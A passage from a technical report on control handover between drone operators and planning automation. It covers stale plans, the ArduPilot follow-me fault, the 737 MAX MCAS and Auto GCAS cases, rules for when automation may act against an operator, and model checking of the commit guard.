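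If the planner commits a plan every 10 seconds and a takeover is equally likely at any moment, roughly 0.4 per cent of takeovers would fall into a gap of 40 milliseconds. With a copy refreshed once a second, which is half a second old on average, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Real figures are probably higher, because the operator and the automation often react to the same event, as in the low-battery crash.

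### A takeover that ArduPilot undid

ArduPilot's developers encountered an extreme form of this problem in 2014. In follow-me mode, a ground station sends a copter a stream of waypoints so that it follows the user. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Copter: Follow-me safety*, Castelnuovo (2014) passed on a report by another developer, Arthur Benemann, that one station sent waypoints more than once a second and that each waypoint forced the copter into guided mode.

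The station was supposed to stop sending waypoints when the pilot chose another mode, but it could detect the change only from the next heartbeat. By then, another waypoint had most likely switched the copter back to guided mode, so the heartbeat reported guided mode and the station kept sending them. The pilot could not end this from the hand-held controller. Someone had to switch off follow-me at the station. Castelnuovo's team had run into the same problem when its station got stuck and sent guided messages continuously.

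The waypoint message both changed the copter's plan and took control of it. Benemann proposed a kind of waypoint that would update the target only if the copter was already in guided mode. After Randy Mackay, another ArduPilot developer, merged the change, a station had to switch the copter to guided mode before sending waypoints. Mackay was unsure how the change would affect fixed-wing aircraft and suggested trying it in simulation.

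This is the clearest published example of the control requirement in working code. The flight controller holds the mode and determines how each waypoint is handled, so it doesn't rely on the station's outdated copy of the mode. Current documentation follows the same pattern. ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode* lists the movement commands available in that mode. PX4's *Guided Course Mode (Fixed-Wing)* lists the commands an aircraft accepts in its mode and adds that the aircraft rejects a new heading if it has no estimate of its horizontal speed.

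A poorly designed planner can still bypass the check by sending a switch to guided mode before every waypoint, which recreates the 2014 fault with two messages instead of one. After an operator takes over, the planner should therefore not be able to return the vehicle to guided mode by itself unless a handover rule allows it.

### Closing the gap

Three measures together close the gap. Programmers have long used similar measures where several programs share data, but the combination here is this report's own inference, and no source cited so far describes a vehicle that uses all three.

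The same component should record who is in control and accept new plans. The flight controller is the natural choice because it receives the hand-held radio's signals first. A planner on the companion computer can still read a copy of the control status to avoid pointless work, but that copy should never determine whether a new plan takes effect.

That component must also check whether the operator is in control and commit the plan in one indivisible operation, so that it can't process a takeover between the two steps. In the example with the 40-millisecond gap, it would receive the plan at 40 milliseconds, find that the operator has been in control since 20, and reject the plan. If the plan arrived at 19 milliseconds, the component would commit it, and the takeover would suspend it one millisecond later. Both orders are safe, but the second is safe only because of the suspension requirement.

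The operation has to cover the whole plan, so that the component accepts every part of it or none. In *GUIDED mode requirement*, a thread on Blue Robotics' forum, the user of an underwater vehicle describes sending it a target position while it was in a mode that holds depth. The vehicle moved to the target depth but ignored the latitude and longitude. That may suit a pilot who is steering horizontally by hand, but with a planner, the vehicle could carry out only part of a route. For instance, it could descend without the sideways movement that would have taken it clear of a rock.

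To meet the freshness requirement, the component needs a validity flag for each plan. It sets the flag when the planner starts to compute the plan, and every handover clears all flags. At the commit, the component accepts the plan only if its flag is still set. If all plans shared one flag, a second computation could set it again after a handover, and the component could then accept an old plan that was still on its way.

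A counter does the same job with less bookkeeping. Suppose the component has counted seven handovers when the planner starts, and the planner attaches the number 7 to its plan. If the operator then takes over and hands back control, the count rises to 9, so the component rejects the plan when it arrives. The counter must not reset to zero if the flight controller restarts in mid-air, or an old plan's number could match the new count by accident.

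The 2014 fix only partly covers this. Ben Nizette, another participant in the thread, pointed out that a copter returning to guided mode might head for an old target, where a person could now be standing. According to Mackay, the copter sets its target to a reasonable stopping point whenever it enters guided mode. This removes the old target from memory, but it doesn't stop a waypoint computed before the takeover from arriving after the copter is back in guided mode.

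### What the planner can do during manual control

While the operator flies, the planner can show nothing, display advice, or queue a plan for approval. No trial cited so far compares these options, so the case for each is based on reasoning.

Silence avoids distracting an operator who is flying close to an obstacle, but it also withholds information the operator may lack. For example, the planner might have calculated that the drone must turn back within a minute to get home, which an operator watching the aircraft can't easily work out.

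With advice, the operator learns the relevant fact and decides how to respond. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe two Drone Response message templates that would suit this. One states an event, the action a drone has taken and the reason for it. The other states an event, the changes it calls for and the reason. Only the second would be accurate during manual control. The system always displays essential alerts but drops lower-priority ones when a screen is full, so a turn-back warning should count as essential, while a message about a slightly shorter route should not.

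A queued plan saves the operator work because one press can approve a complete route, but the plan can become outdated while it waits for approval. After 20 seconds at 15 metres per second, the drone may be 300 metres from where the route begins. Humphrey and colleagues report from experience that operators reject poor plans and won't tolerate planning software that is too slow. An operator who has rejected several bad routes may stop looking at new ones.

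The planner also shouldn't keep proposing a plan that the operator has turned down. In Drone Response, a drone that has spotted a possible victim can report the same sighting again after the operator has overruled it. The operator's answer therefore feeds into the drone's confidence in the sighting, and the drone ignores the sighting once that confidence falls below a threshold. A planner could treat a rejected route the same way until something relevant changes.

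Queued plans conflict with the freshness requirement. Approval leads to a handback, which counts as a handover and makes the plan stale, so the vehicle would have to reject the plan the operator has just approved. An engineer could make an exception for handbacks that approve a plan, but the vehicle could then carry out a plan that had waited too long. It is safer to treat the queued plan as a draft. After the handback, the planner recomputes the route, starting from the draft, which should usually be quick. If the result is almost the same, the vehicle commits it. If it differs noticeably, for example because it now crosses a road, the operator should see it first because they have not approved that route.

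When the operator is flying by hand, showing the new plan as advice seems the best default. Queueing the plan is worth the extra complexity when the operator expects to fly by hand only briefly. Showing nothing is better when the operator is landing or flying close to people.

### What to recompute at handback

The vehicle's position, speed, heading and battery charge have changed during manual flight, so the planner has to start from current values for all of them. Mavridou and colleagues found that when one of the benchmark autopilots began to hold the aircraft's bank angle, it used the angle from the previous step, 0.025 seconds earlier, instead of the current one. In the model checker's counterexample, the aircraft was banked at 90 degrees and the target should have been 30, but the autopilot set it to 0. A real aircraft can't roll that far in so short a time, so the error would normally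 be tiny, but it could be large if the value were a second old.

The list of tasks may be out of date as well. An operator who searched the last two fields while flying the drone manually doesn't want it to search them again, but the mission software still lists them as open. The planner can compare the flown path with the remaining waypoints and suggest which ones to drop. These suggestions may be wrong, because the drone can fly over a field without searching it.

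Permissions can change too. In Drone Response, each drone must lease exclusive air tunnels that match its planned flight path before it flies. After a manual detour, the drone may be outside its tunnel, and the way back may cross another drone's leased tunnel. The planner would need a new lease before the vehicle could commit that route.

The reason for the takeover is the hardest thing to recover. If the operator took over to avoid a crane that is not on the map, a planner with perfect data on position, battery, tasks and leases will send the drone back towards the crane. The drone over the sunlit river has the same problem, since its sensors are still unreliable at handback. The operator could spend a few seconds at handback picking a reason from a short list, or the planner could avoid the area where the takeover happened until the operator clears it. The second option takes none of the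 operator's time at handback, but if the avoided area is too large, it can leave the drone with no route home.

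## When the automation may act against the operator

The control requirement blocks every automated change of plan while the operator is in control, even one that would stop the operator from flying the vehicle into a hill. It is based on the premise that the operator's control always takes priority over the automation's plan. Pilots and engineers dispute that premise, and the best-documented cases on each side come from crewed aircraft.

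### Why the operator should come first

The operator is usually responsible for the flight, but it is hard to hold someone responsible for an aircraft that can override them. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, describes pilots as adamant about having final authority over their aircraft.

The operator may also know something that the sensors miss or measure wrongly, as with the unmapped crane and the sunlit river.

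The third reason is speed. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that a machine will often win a disagreement simply because it acts faster. Giving both sides equal authority would therefore favour the automation in practice.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like its predecessor. MCAS pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, but only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the crash of Lion Air flight 610, from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes what MCAS did when a sensor was wrong.

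The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high from take-off, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

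KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations in just over five minutes, and the crew brought the nose back up after every one. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer held the switches for one to four seconds at a time, usually less than the captain had. In the last minute, the stabiliser moved from 5.4 degrees on its scale to 0.3, close to the nose-down end. The first officer pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, which was not enough to hold the altitude. All 189 people on board died.

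The pilots could override MCAS and did so more than 20 times, but each override lasted only about five seconds. They could have stopped it permanently with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the previous flight, which had the same fault, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and then used these switches. The accident crew never identified the problem. Neither the flight manual nor their training covered MCAS, and they were also dealing with several other alerts.

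Boeing had also disabled a more instinctive override while MCAS was active. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down even while the pilot was pulling back.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and fully correct each activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. But if pilots only partly correct each activation, the remaining stabiliser movement accumulates. The stabiliser could move by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, but that limit did not apply to the total, and in the last minute it moved by about twice that.

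A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019*. The American NTSB and the French BEA objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). The NTSB added that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. Crew errors may well have contributed, but the design still relied on pilots to diagnose a fault while the automation repeated it every few seconds.

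Strict operator priority would have prevented both accidents, because MCAS acted only while a pilot was flying. But it would also have blocked MCAS when the sensor was right.

### Pilots who cannot respond

A rule that gives the pilot priority doesn't help a pilot who has fainted. In hard turns, fighter pilots can lose consciousness or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

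Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* why warnings proved insufficient. False alarms erode pilots' trust, an unconscious pilot can't react, and a disoriented pilot may misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent. It detects this by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. According to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, the pilot is without control for one second or less in most cases.

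The developers of the Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding a collision third. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes work on an open-source version, explains that the software therefore switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up from the wrong attitude could cause a crash. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no comparable check and acted on one sensor's reading while the other sensor's differed by 21 degrees.

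To find out when an automatic recovery would get in a pilot's way, the developers of Auto GCAS had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. The system waits until that limit has passed, but it must act before the last moment at which a full pull-up would clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between those two moments the nuisance budget. Earlier systems used height above the ground, but the developers measured time, and the same time limit suited different aircraft.

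The late trigger also weakens the objection that the system overrules the pilot. According to Aviation Today (2018), a conscious pilot who had their bearings would have reacted by then. Plane & Pilot reports that pilots accepted this. They told the developers that if they had only split seconds left, they obviously didn't understand the situation and should be taken "out of the loop."

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off before they need it, and Lockheed Martin lists an override function. There is more disagreement about how easily a pilot should be able to override a recovery. According to NLR, the test team first let the pilot do so at any time, but changed its view after extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots. A disoriented pilot may push the stick the wrong way, so an override that responded to any stick movement would fail the pilot the system is meant to save. Pressing a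 dedicated switch is better evidence that the pilot intends to override the recovery.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in what appears to be an earlier count, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Both organisations helped develop the system, and every save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept for the student pilot who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness after the system had begun levelling the wings. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no such crash in the eight or more years after installation.

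Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. But they warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much may fly more aggressively and expect it to step in.

The case for letting automation act against the operator is weaker in some ways on an unmanned vehicle, because the operator can't black out from hard turns and nobody is aboard to save. But the operator may be watching delayed video and see an approaching wall too late.

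### Scoring a disagreement

Many conflicts leave enough time to consult the operator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues handle these with a conflict decision graph, a set of branching rules for one kind of decision. Drone Response has such graphs for computer vision and for problems with the drone itself. The published example concerns a drone that may have spotted someone drowning.

The vision software gives each detection two scores between 0 and 1. Confidence, c, is the probability that the software has classified the object correctly. Certainty, r, reflects how far that result can be trusted, given the noise in the image and the difference between the scene and the training data. Three thresholds sort the scores:

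| Score | Range | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | c < T₁ | Ignore |
| Confidence | T₁ ≤ c ≤ T₂ | Low |
| Confidence | c > T₂ | High |
| Certainty | r < Tᵣ | Low |
| Certainty | r ≥ Tᵣ | High |

If confidence is low but certainty is high, the drone does nothing, because the low confidence is well founded. If both are low, the drone asks the operator to confirm the sighting and waits up to a time limit, which starts at a default value and changes with the operator's estimated workload. If the operator confirms the sighting in time, the drone raises an alert and can begin to track the person.

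Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest setting all three thresholds low when a life is at stake, so that the operator sees more detections. Lowering T₁ does this, but lowering Tᵣ can do the opposite. Suppose T₁ is 0.3, T₂ is 0.7 and a detection scores 0.5 for both confidence and certainty. The drone prompts the operator if Tᵣ is 0.6, but if Tᵣ is 0.4, the detection counts as certain and the drone flies on without prompting. An engineer configuring a search for a drowning person would want a low T₁ and a high Tᵣ.

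The graph also limits repeated conflicts, because the operator's earlier answers and the location of a sighting both affect the confidence score. If every refusal halved the score, a sighting that began at 0.8 would fall below a T₁ of 0.3 after two refusals, and the drone would then ignore it, at least for a time. MCAS did not record earlier corrections, so the captain's twentieth had no more lasting effect than the first.

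The same method needs a change to handle a failing battery. An operator's rejection of a sighting is evidence about whether a person is there, but rejecting a return to launch doesn't change the battery's charge. The software should stop repeating the manoeuvre but keep its estimate of the charge and continue to display the warning.

### When the operator does not answer

Cleland-Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens when the waiting time expires. In their description of the graph, the drone takes no action, but elsewhere in the paper the decision returns to the drone, which can then track the possible victim. Tracking is the better default for a search, because a real person may die if the drone ignores them, while following a floating log by mistake wastes only a few minutes.

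An operator's silence means something different when the automation is about to take control. Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, says the system prompts the pilot and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. This works because almost any pilot who was able to would pull up before hitting the ground, but an operator who ignores a proposed detour may just have both hands busy.

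Silence justifies overruling an operator only if someone able to respond would almost certainly have answered by then. Otherwise, the vehicle should leave control where it is and ask again at a sensible interval.

### What an exception must specify

An engineer can allow for such cases by adding an alternative to the control requirement:

□(commitₚ → (auto ∨ (exception ∧ permittedₚ)))

*Exception* is true while an exception is in force, and *permittedₚ* is true if plan p is an action that the exception allows. The control record needs a separate value for this period, because if the value were "automation", the planner could commit an unrelated route during those few seconds.

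The rule for an *exception* has to specify what triggers it, what the automation may do, how long it may act, how the operator is notified and how control returns to the operator. Comparing MCAS with Auto GCAS suggests what each of these provisions should contain.

The automation should act against the operator when a second source confirms a measured danger and a capable operator would already have acted. If the sources disagree, the vehicle should only warn the operator.

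The automation should be allowed only the smallest action that removes the danger. Refusing a dangerous command, as a request filter does, interferes less than steering the vehicle. If the automation has to steer, a fixed manoeuvre is easier to predict and test than a newly computed route. An F-16 climbs well enough to need only one fixed manoeuvre. Slower aircraft need at least three, according to the FAA VAIL Project: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. Any limit on the action must apply to the total effect of repeated activations.

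The exception should end as soon as the danger passes, its time limit expires or the operator overrides it. After an override, it should stay off until the operator re-enables it or a new danger arises. The rule must define "new", or the same faulty reading could trigger the exception again five seconds later.

The automation should notify the operator before it acts, if there is time. F-16 pilots see two arrowheads move towards each other on their display as an automatic pull-up approaches. The Lion Air crew got no alert that their two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but KNKT found that the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

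Control should normally return to the operator, with the vehicle in a state they can manage. Auto GCAS leaves the aircraft climbing with its wings level. A drone would also need the same check of control positions that is made when control passes between consoles.

### A low battery during manual flight

The return to launch that preceded the vertical take-off drone's crash would not qualify as an exception, because the pilot was already responding and much smaller actions were available.

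A narrower rule could cover an operator who keeps the vehicle hovering until the battery is almost empty. The table compares the two rules, with illustrative numbers for the second.

| | Return to launch | Controlled descent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Battery below a preset level | Just enough flight time left to land, and the drone is not descending |
| Permitted action | Climb, fly home and land | Descend at 2 metres per second while the operator steers sideways |
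| Duration | The whole flight home | Until touchdown or an override |
| Notice | Battery alert | Ten-second countdown that names the action |
| Return of control | Operator changes mode | Operator presses a switch, and the descent does not restart by itself |

From a height of 60 metres, the descent takes 30 seconds. Adding a 10-second countdown and a 10-second reserve, the trigger should come when 50 seconds of flight remain. From 20 metres, it can come as late as 30 seconds. Like Auto GCAS, this rule is based on the time left to act, which a fixed battery percentage does not measure.

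If the pilot of the crashed drone had been flying under this rule, the descent would have kept the trigger from firing. The rule would need a longer margin in fixed-wing flight, because the aircraft has to slow to a hover before it can land. For the drone over the river, the rule also works better than an ordinary land-in-place failsafe, because the operator can steer towards the bank on the way down.

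The weak point is the estimate of remaining flight time. A battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard, so a strong gust could make it look emptier than it is. The software could compare the voltage with the charge used since take-off and, if the two disagree, warn the operator instead of descending automatically. Putting "do no harm" first in this way means accepting that some batteries would fail without an automatic descent.

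The operator may also override the descent, and the drone may then run out of power. That can be a reasonable risk if the drone is ten metres short of the bank, and the operator can judge that better than software that can't distinguish water from grass.

When several minutes of flight remain, there is still time to suggest a return to launch to the operator. If the radio link fails and its timeout expires, no operator is in control, so the automation can fly the drone home without needing an exception.

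## Model checking the control and replanning logic

A guard on the commit may contain only two or three conditions, and each can look right on its own. But many of the failures described so far depended on the order of events, such as a waypoint that arrived just after a mode change. An engineer can think of or test only some of these orders, while a model checker checks every order its model allows.

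A model checker needs a model of the system and a property the model should satisfy. Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, describe three possible outcomes: the model satisfies the property, the tool returns a counterexample, or the tool can't finish the search, in which case it is unknown whether the property holds. A counterexample doesn't prove that the design is faulty, because the engineer may have written the property or the model incorrectly.

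### A model with twelve states

A model of the guard needs only three variables. Control is with the operator or the automation. The planner is idle, computing or ready. A flag is up if the plan is still valid and down if it isn't. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, called states. At the start, the automation is in control, the planner is idle and the flag is down. Five events can change the state:

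| Event | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Planner is idle | Planner computes, flag goes up |
| Finish | Planner is computing | Planner is ready |
| Takeover | Automation is in control | Operator is in control, flag goes down |
| Handback | Operator is in control | Automation is in control, flag goes down |
| Commit | Planner is ready and the guard is true | Planner is idle, flag goes down |

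The model contains no positions or maps. It assumes that the operator moves the vehicle during manual control, so every handover makes any existing plan stale. Only ten of the twelve states can occur, because the flag is never set while the planner is idle.

Suppose the guard tests only whether the automation is in control. The property to check is that the flag is up just before every commit. The checker follows every possible event from the initial state, then every event from each new state, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. Here it finds one after five events:

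| Event | Control | Planner | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Initial state) | Automation | Idle | Down |
| Start | Automation | Computing | Up |
| Takeover | Operator | Computing | Down |
| Handback | Automation | Computing | Down |
| Finish | Automation | Ready | Down |
| Commit | Automation | Idle | Down |

The operator moved the vehicle between the takeover and the handback, but the vehicle commits a route that the planner computed for the old position. This is one of the five shortest counterexamples. In two of the other four, the planner starts while the operator is already flying. An engineer who worries only about takeovers could easily miss those two.

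If the guard also requires the flag to be up, the last event in the table is no longer possible. The checker searches all ten states and finds no violation.

This result is weaker than it looks because the guard and the property now test the same flag, so the property can't fail even if the flag is wrong. Suppose a programmer lowers the flag at a takeover but forgets to lower it at a handback. The operator takes over, the planner starts, and the operator hands back control. The vehicle then commits the finished but stale plan with the flag still up, and the checker reports no violation.

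The property can catch this mistake only if it uses information that the guard doesn't read. The engineer can add a variable that records whether any handover has occurred since the computation began, and require it to be false at every commit. The extra variable doubles the number of combinations to 24, and the checker then finds the faulty sequence.

### Checking that the planner can still replan

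The corrected guard creates another problem. When it rejects a stale plan, the planner stays in its ready state. The planner can start a new computation only when it is idle, and only a commit makes it idle. The vehicle therefore can't replan for the rest of the flight, however often the operator takes over and hands back control.

A property in computation tree logic, one of the two languages Rodrigues used for transfers between stations, reveals this:

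AG EF commit

AG means "in every reachable state", and EF means "at least one continuation leads to", so the property requires that a commit always remain possible. Six of the ten states violate it. They include the state in which the planner has finished a valid plan while the operator is flying, because the handback will make that plan stale.

The repair is a sixth event, discard, which returns the planner to idle if it is ready and the flag is down. With this event, a commit is possible from all ten states.

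The checker rejects the stronger property AG AF commit, which requires every continuation to lead to a commit. Its counterexample is a run in which the operator interrupts every computation forever. The planner doesn't need to change to prevent this, since an operator is entitled to keep taking over. The progress requirement excludes the run because it applies only while the automation keeps control.

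If the model allows a computation to go on forever, the checker will report that too. The engineer can exclude such runs with a fairness condition, which makes the checker ignore runs in which an expected event never happens. This assumes that the real planner always finishes its computation, so the proof doesn't apply if the planner hangs.

### Models that include manual control

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) contains the closest published counterpart to this guard. It describes two teams of people and drones in a disaster area. Bronze commanders watch the drones' video and can fly them by hand, while silver commanders set tasks and can ask a planner for routes. The model has 11 agents: three drones, three bronze commanders, two silver commanders, two planners and the environment. The model checker is MCMAS, a tool for systems of interacting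 agents.

When a drone loses contact, the silver commander stops the team's other drone and requests a new route for it. The planner checks whether a bronze commander has taken manual control of that drone. If so, the planner can refuse the request. Otherwise it computes a route and the drone sets off.

The model therefore represents who is in control, but the check comes before the computation instead of before the commit. One of the formulas requires the drone to be moving towards its new task in the step immediately after the planner computes the route. That leaves no step for a takeover and a handback, so the model can't show the stale-plan fault. A real planner that takes 10 seconds leaves plenty of time for both.

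The drones in this model can also reject a takeover while they are avoiding an intruder, flying too high or running out of battery. Under that rule, the pilot whose drone began to climb on a low battery could not have taken back control. MCMAS can prove that the model obeys the rule, but it cannot show whether the rule is wise.

MCMAS checked 31 formulas over about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states in 9.5 seconds. A program that visited a billion states per second would need about 2 × 10²² years to visit them all. Symbolic model checking avoids this by representing huge sets of states with compact expressions.

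In the study's published counterexample, a silver commander refused to authorise a failing drone's crash into the team's own hangar. This violated a formula that required the authorisation, but it isn't a design error. An engineer has to judge such results manually, which the study lists as a limitation.

Another limitation, which matters more for control status, is that every agent in the model can observe the others' actions instantly. The study uses this only where agents have to coordinate, but that is where delays do harm. A model without delays could not have reproduced ArduPilot's follow-me fault, which occurred because the ground station received notice of the pilot's mode change too late.

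*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) used a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner and the model checker PKind. One requirement was that altitude control engages when someone has selected it, the competing flight-path mode is off, and the stick is sending no manual pitch or roll command. Heading control had a similar condition. But moving the thrust levers by hand did not disengage the automatic throttle, so the requirements treated control separately for each function.

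A condition that tests the stick's position misses a pilot who deliberately holds it in the centre. The study still shows why control logic suits model checking. Most of the 20 properties needed assumptions about the aircraft's physics that the tool could not verify, but the six about mode logic did not.

### A search team in Java PathFinder

A model can also represent control indirectly. In *Modeling UASs for Role Fusion and Human Machine Interface Optimization*, Gledhill, Mercer and Goodrich (2013) modelled a wilderness search by a mission manager, a vehicle operator and a video operator, with two screens and one aircraft. They wrote a state machine in Java for each person, each screen and the aircraft, then used Java PathFinder, a model checker for compiled Java programs, to explore how the state machines behaved together.

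When the video operator sees a likely target, the vehicle operator can direct the aircraft back to it by hand. The model has a "flyby" state for the operator and a "paused" state for the flight plan, but no separate record of who is in control. An engineer would have to infer this from those states before checking a rule about who is in control.

The model nevertheless showed that the team had difficulty resuming the flight plan at handback after a flyby, and that the team also needed a list of waiting flyby requests. Gledhill and colleagues added visible queues to both screens and let the operator's screen store several flight plans. They then realised that the same problems had occurred in field trials, where nobody had documented them.

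Storing a flight plan makes it easier to resume but doesn't keep it up to date. The model represents the plan as an amount of flying time, so it can't be used to check whether a stored route still suits the aircraft's new position.

Java PathFinder also found a fault that depended on timing. The model has 69 tasks and events of uncertain duration. Landing, for example, can take anywhere from 60 to 1,800 time units. Checking every value was not feasible, so Gledhill and colleagues limited the choices:

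| Durations allowed | States explored |
|---|---|
| Maximum only | 16 |
| Minimum only | 124 |
| Minimum or maximum | 3,911 |
| Minimum, mean or maximum | 51,344 |

The checker found an infinite loop when each duration could be either its minimum or its maximum. The people in the model used a communication protocol that worked only with particular delays. The 3,911 states are from the corrected model, which passed in 6 seconds. The largest check took about 52 seconds and found no further violation of the stated conditions. All four checks would have missed an error that occurs only at some other duration.

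### ICAROUS in Spin

Humphrey and Muñoz's model of ICAROUS, NASA's software for unmanned aircraft, does not include an operator or a control status. One of the errors they found would still be a concern during a handover.

The decision-making component of ICAROUS runs one handler at a time. A handler is a routine for one part of the flight. This model has three, listed here from highest to lowest priority: landing, following the flight plan and take-off. The developers knew that the flight-plan handler did not start after take-off as intended, and had added code to start it separately. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to find the cause.

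They modelled the decision-making, the guidance and part of the simulation software in Spin, a checker designed for interacting processes. Each waypoint took between one and three steps to reach, and Spin could choose any of these. The work uncovered three errors in turn:

- After take-off, the model ran in circles without making progress. The flight-plan handler was waiting for a variable to change to "flight", but nothing ever changed it.
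- Once the handler started, it sent the same flight plan repeatedly. This violated a property that it should do so exactly once.
- When landing interrupted the flight-plan handler, the software marked the handler as done without running its final routine. A variable that recorded the plan as engaged therefore stayed true after landing had taken over.

The last error left a false record after one part of the software took over from another. A guard that relied on such a record could block a new plan or admit an old one. Humphrey and Muñoz changed the software to run the interrupted handler's final routine. The last version of the model satisfied all the properties they report checking successfully.

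### Comparing the system with the operator's beliefs

Model checkers can also help engineers find mode confusion. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews several ways to do this.

The simplest check needs only a model of the device and its display. In one example, researchers checked an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The pump was supposed to show one of three messages on the top line of its display whenever it was delivering medicine, and at no other time. The check showed that pressing a function key could replace the message while delivery continued. This proves that the display can omit important information, but not that a nurse would be misled, because the model doesn't include the nurse.

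Other researchers add a model of what the operator believes and use the checker to find states in which that belief differs from what the system is doing. For example, suppose a pilot believes that moving the stick always gives them control. During a mission, a PX4 failsafe triggers, and the aircraft holds its position in the pause before the failsafe action. If the pilot then moves the stick, they believe they are flying, but the automation is still in control. An engineer could add a message that the aircraft has ignored the stick, model how the message corrects the pilot's belief, and repeat the check.

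Researchers used this method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. A pilot who sets an altitude expects the aircraft to level off there, but in some combinations of modes it keeps climbing, possibly into another aircraft's airspace. The researchers compared a simplified version of the pilot's understanding with the autopilot's actual modes and reproduced conditions that could lead the aircraft to climb past the set altitude.

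The comparison can also guide display design. Some researchers look for the simplest set of operator beliefs that never leads to a harmful mismatch. The display must then give the operator enough information to maintain those beliefs.

Another approach models the procedures people use to reach their goals. Bolton and colleagues describe a caller who puts one person on hold to ring an emergency number, then wants to pass the advice on to that person. The telephone can't put emergency calls on hold, so the caller can't get back to the first person. A checker can detect that the telephone blocks the usual procedure. For a drone, it could check whether the takeover procedure taught to operators works in every mode.

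All of this depends on how well the model represents a person. Bolton and colleagues cite the objection that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for them to work through. Javaux partly addressed this by letting rarely used knowledge fade from the model. This approach would suit failsafes, since an operator may go many flights without having to override one.

In MCMAS, an agent "knows" whatever is true in every state consistent with its local state. A commander with the right information on the screen could therefore count as knowing it without having looked.

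The detailed comparisons of systems and beliefs appear to be mostly from before 2013. More recent work addresses mode confusion through display design. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for drone fleets, describes changes of control as among the most mentally demanding events for a supervisor. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode and the conditions that will change it, and give clear notice of each change. An engineer could express part of this recommendation as a property for a model checker to verify, namely that whenever the mode changes without a command from the operator, a notice appears in the next step.

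### Too many states

The number of states grows quickly as a model gains variables. One vehicle in the small model has 12 combinations, but ten such vehicles have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Symbolic methods can handle far larger numbers, as the MCMAS study shows, but how well they work depends on the model's structure. Continuous quantities such as speed and battery charge are harder to handle. According to Bolton and colleagues, the techniques available in 2013 could handle no more than about six of them.

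Complicated properties also take longer to check. Humphrey and Muñoz showed that the aircraft in their model reaches waypoint 4 before waypoint 5, but Spin could not finish checking a longer property covering the order of all the waypoints, even with much more memory. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the formula.

### Missing time and hidden steps

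The small model records the order of events but not how long they take, so it can't show whether a new plan arrives within 8 seconds. Some model checkers, such as Uppaal, include clocks for questions like this.

More seriously, the small model omits any delay within the commit, treating it as a single event. Real software may check the guard and then put the plan into effect a few milliseconds later. An engineer can represent this delay by giving the planner a fourth value, "approved", between ready and idle, which raises the number of combinations to 16. The checker then finds a new counterexample in which the planner starts and finishes, the guard approves the plan, the operator takes over, and the vehicle commits the plan during manual control.

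The proof from the original model therefore applies only to software that performs the check and the commit as one indivisible operation.

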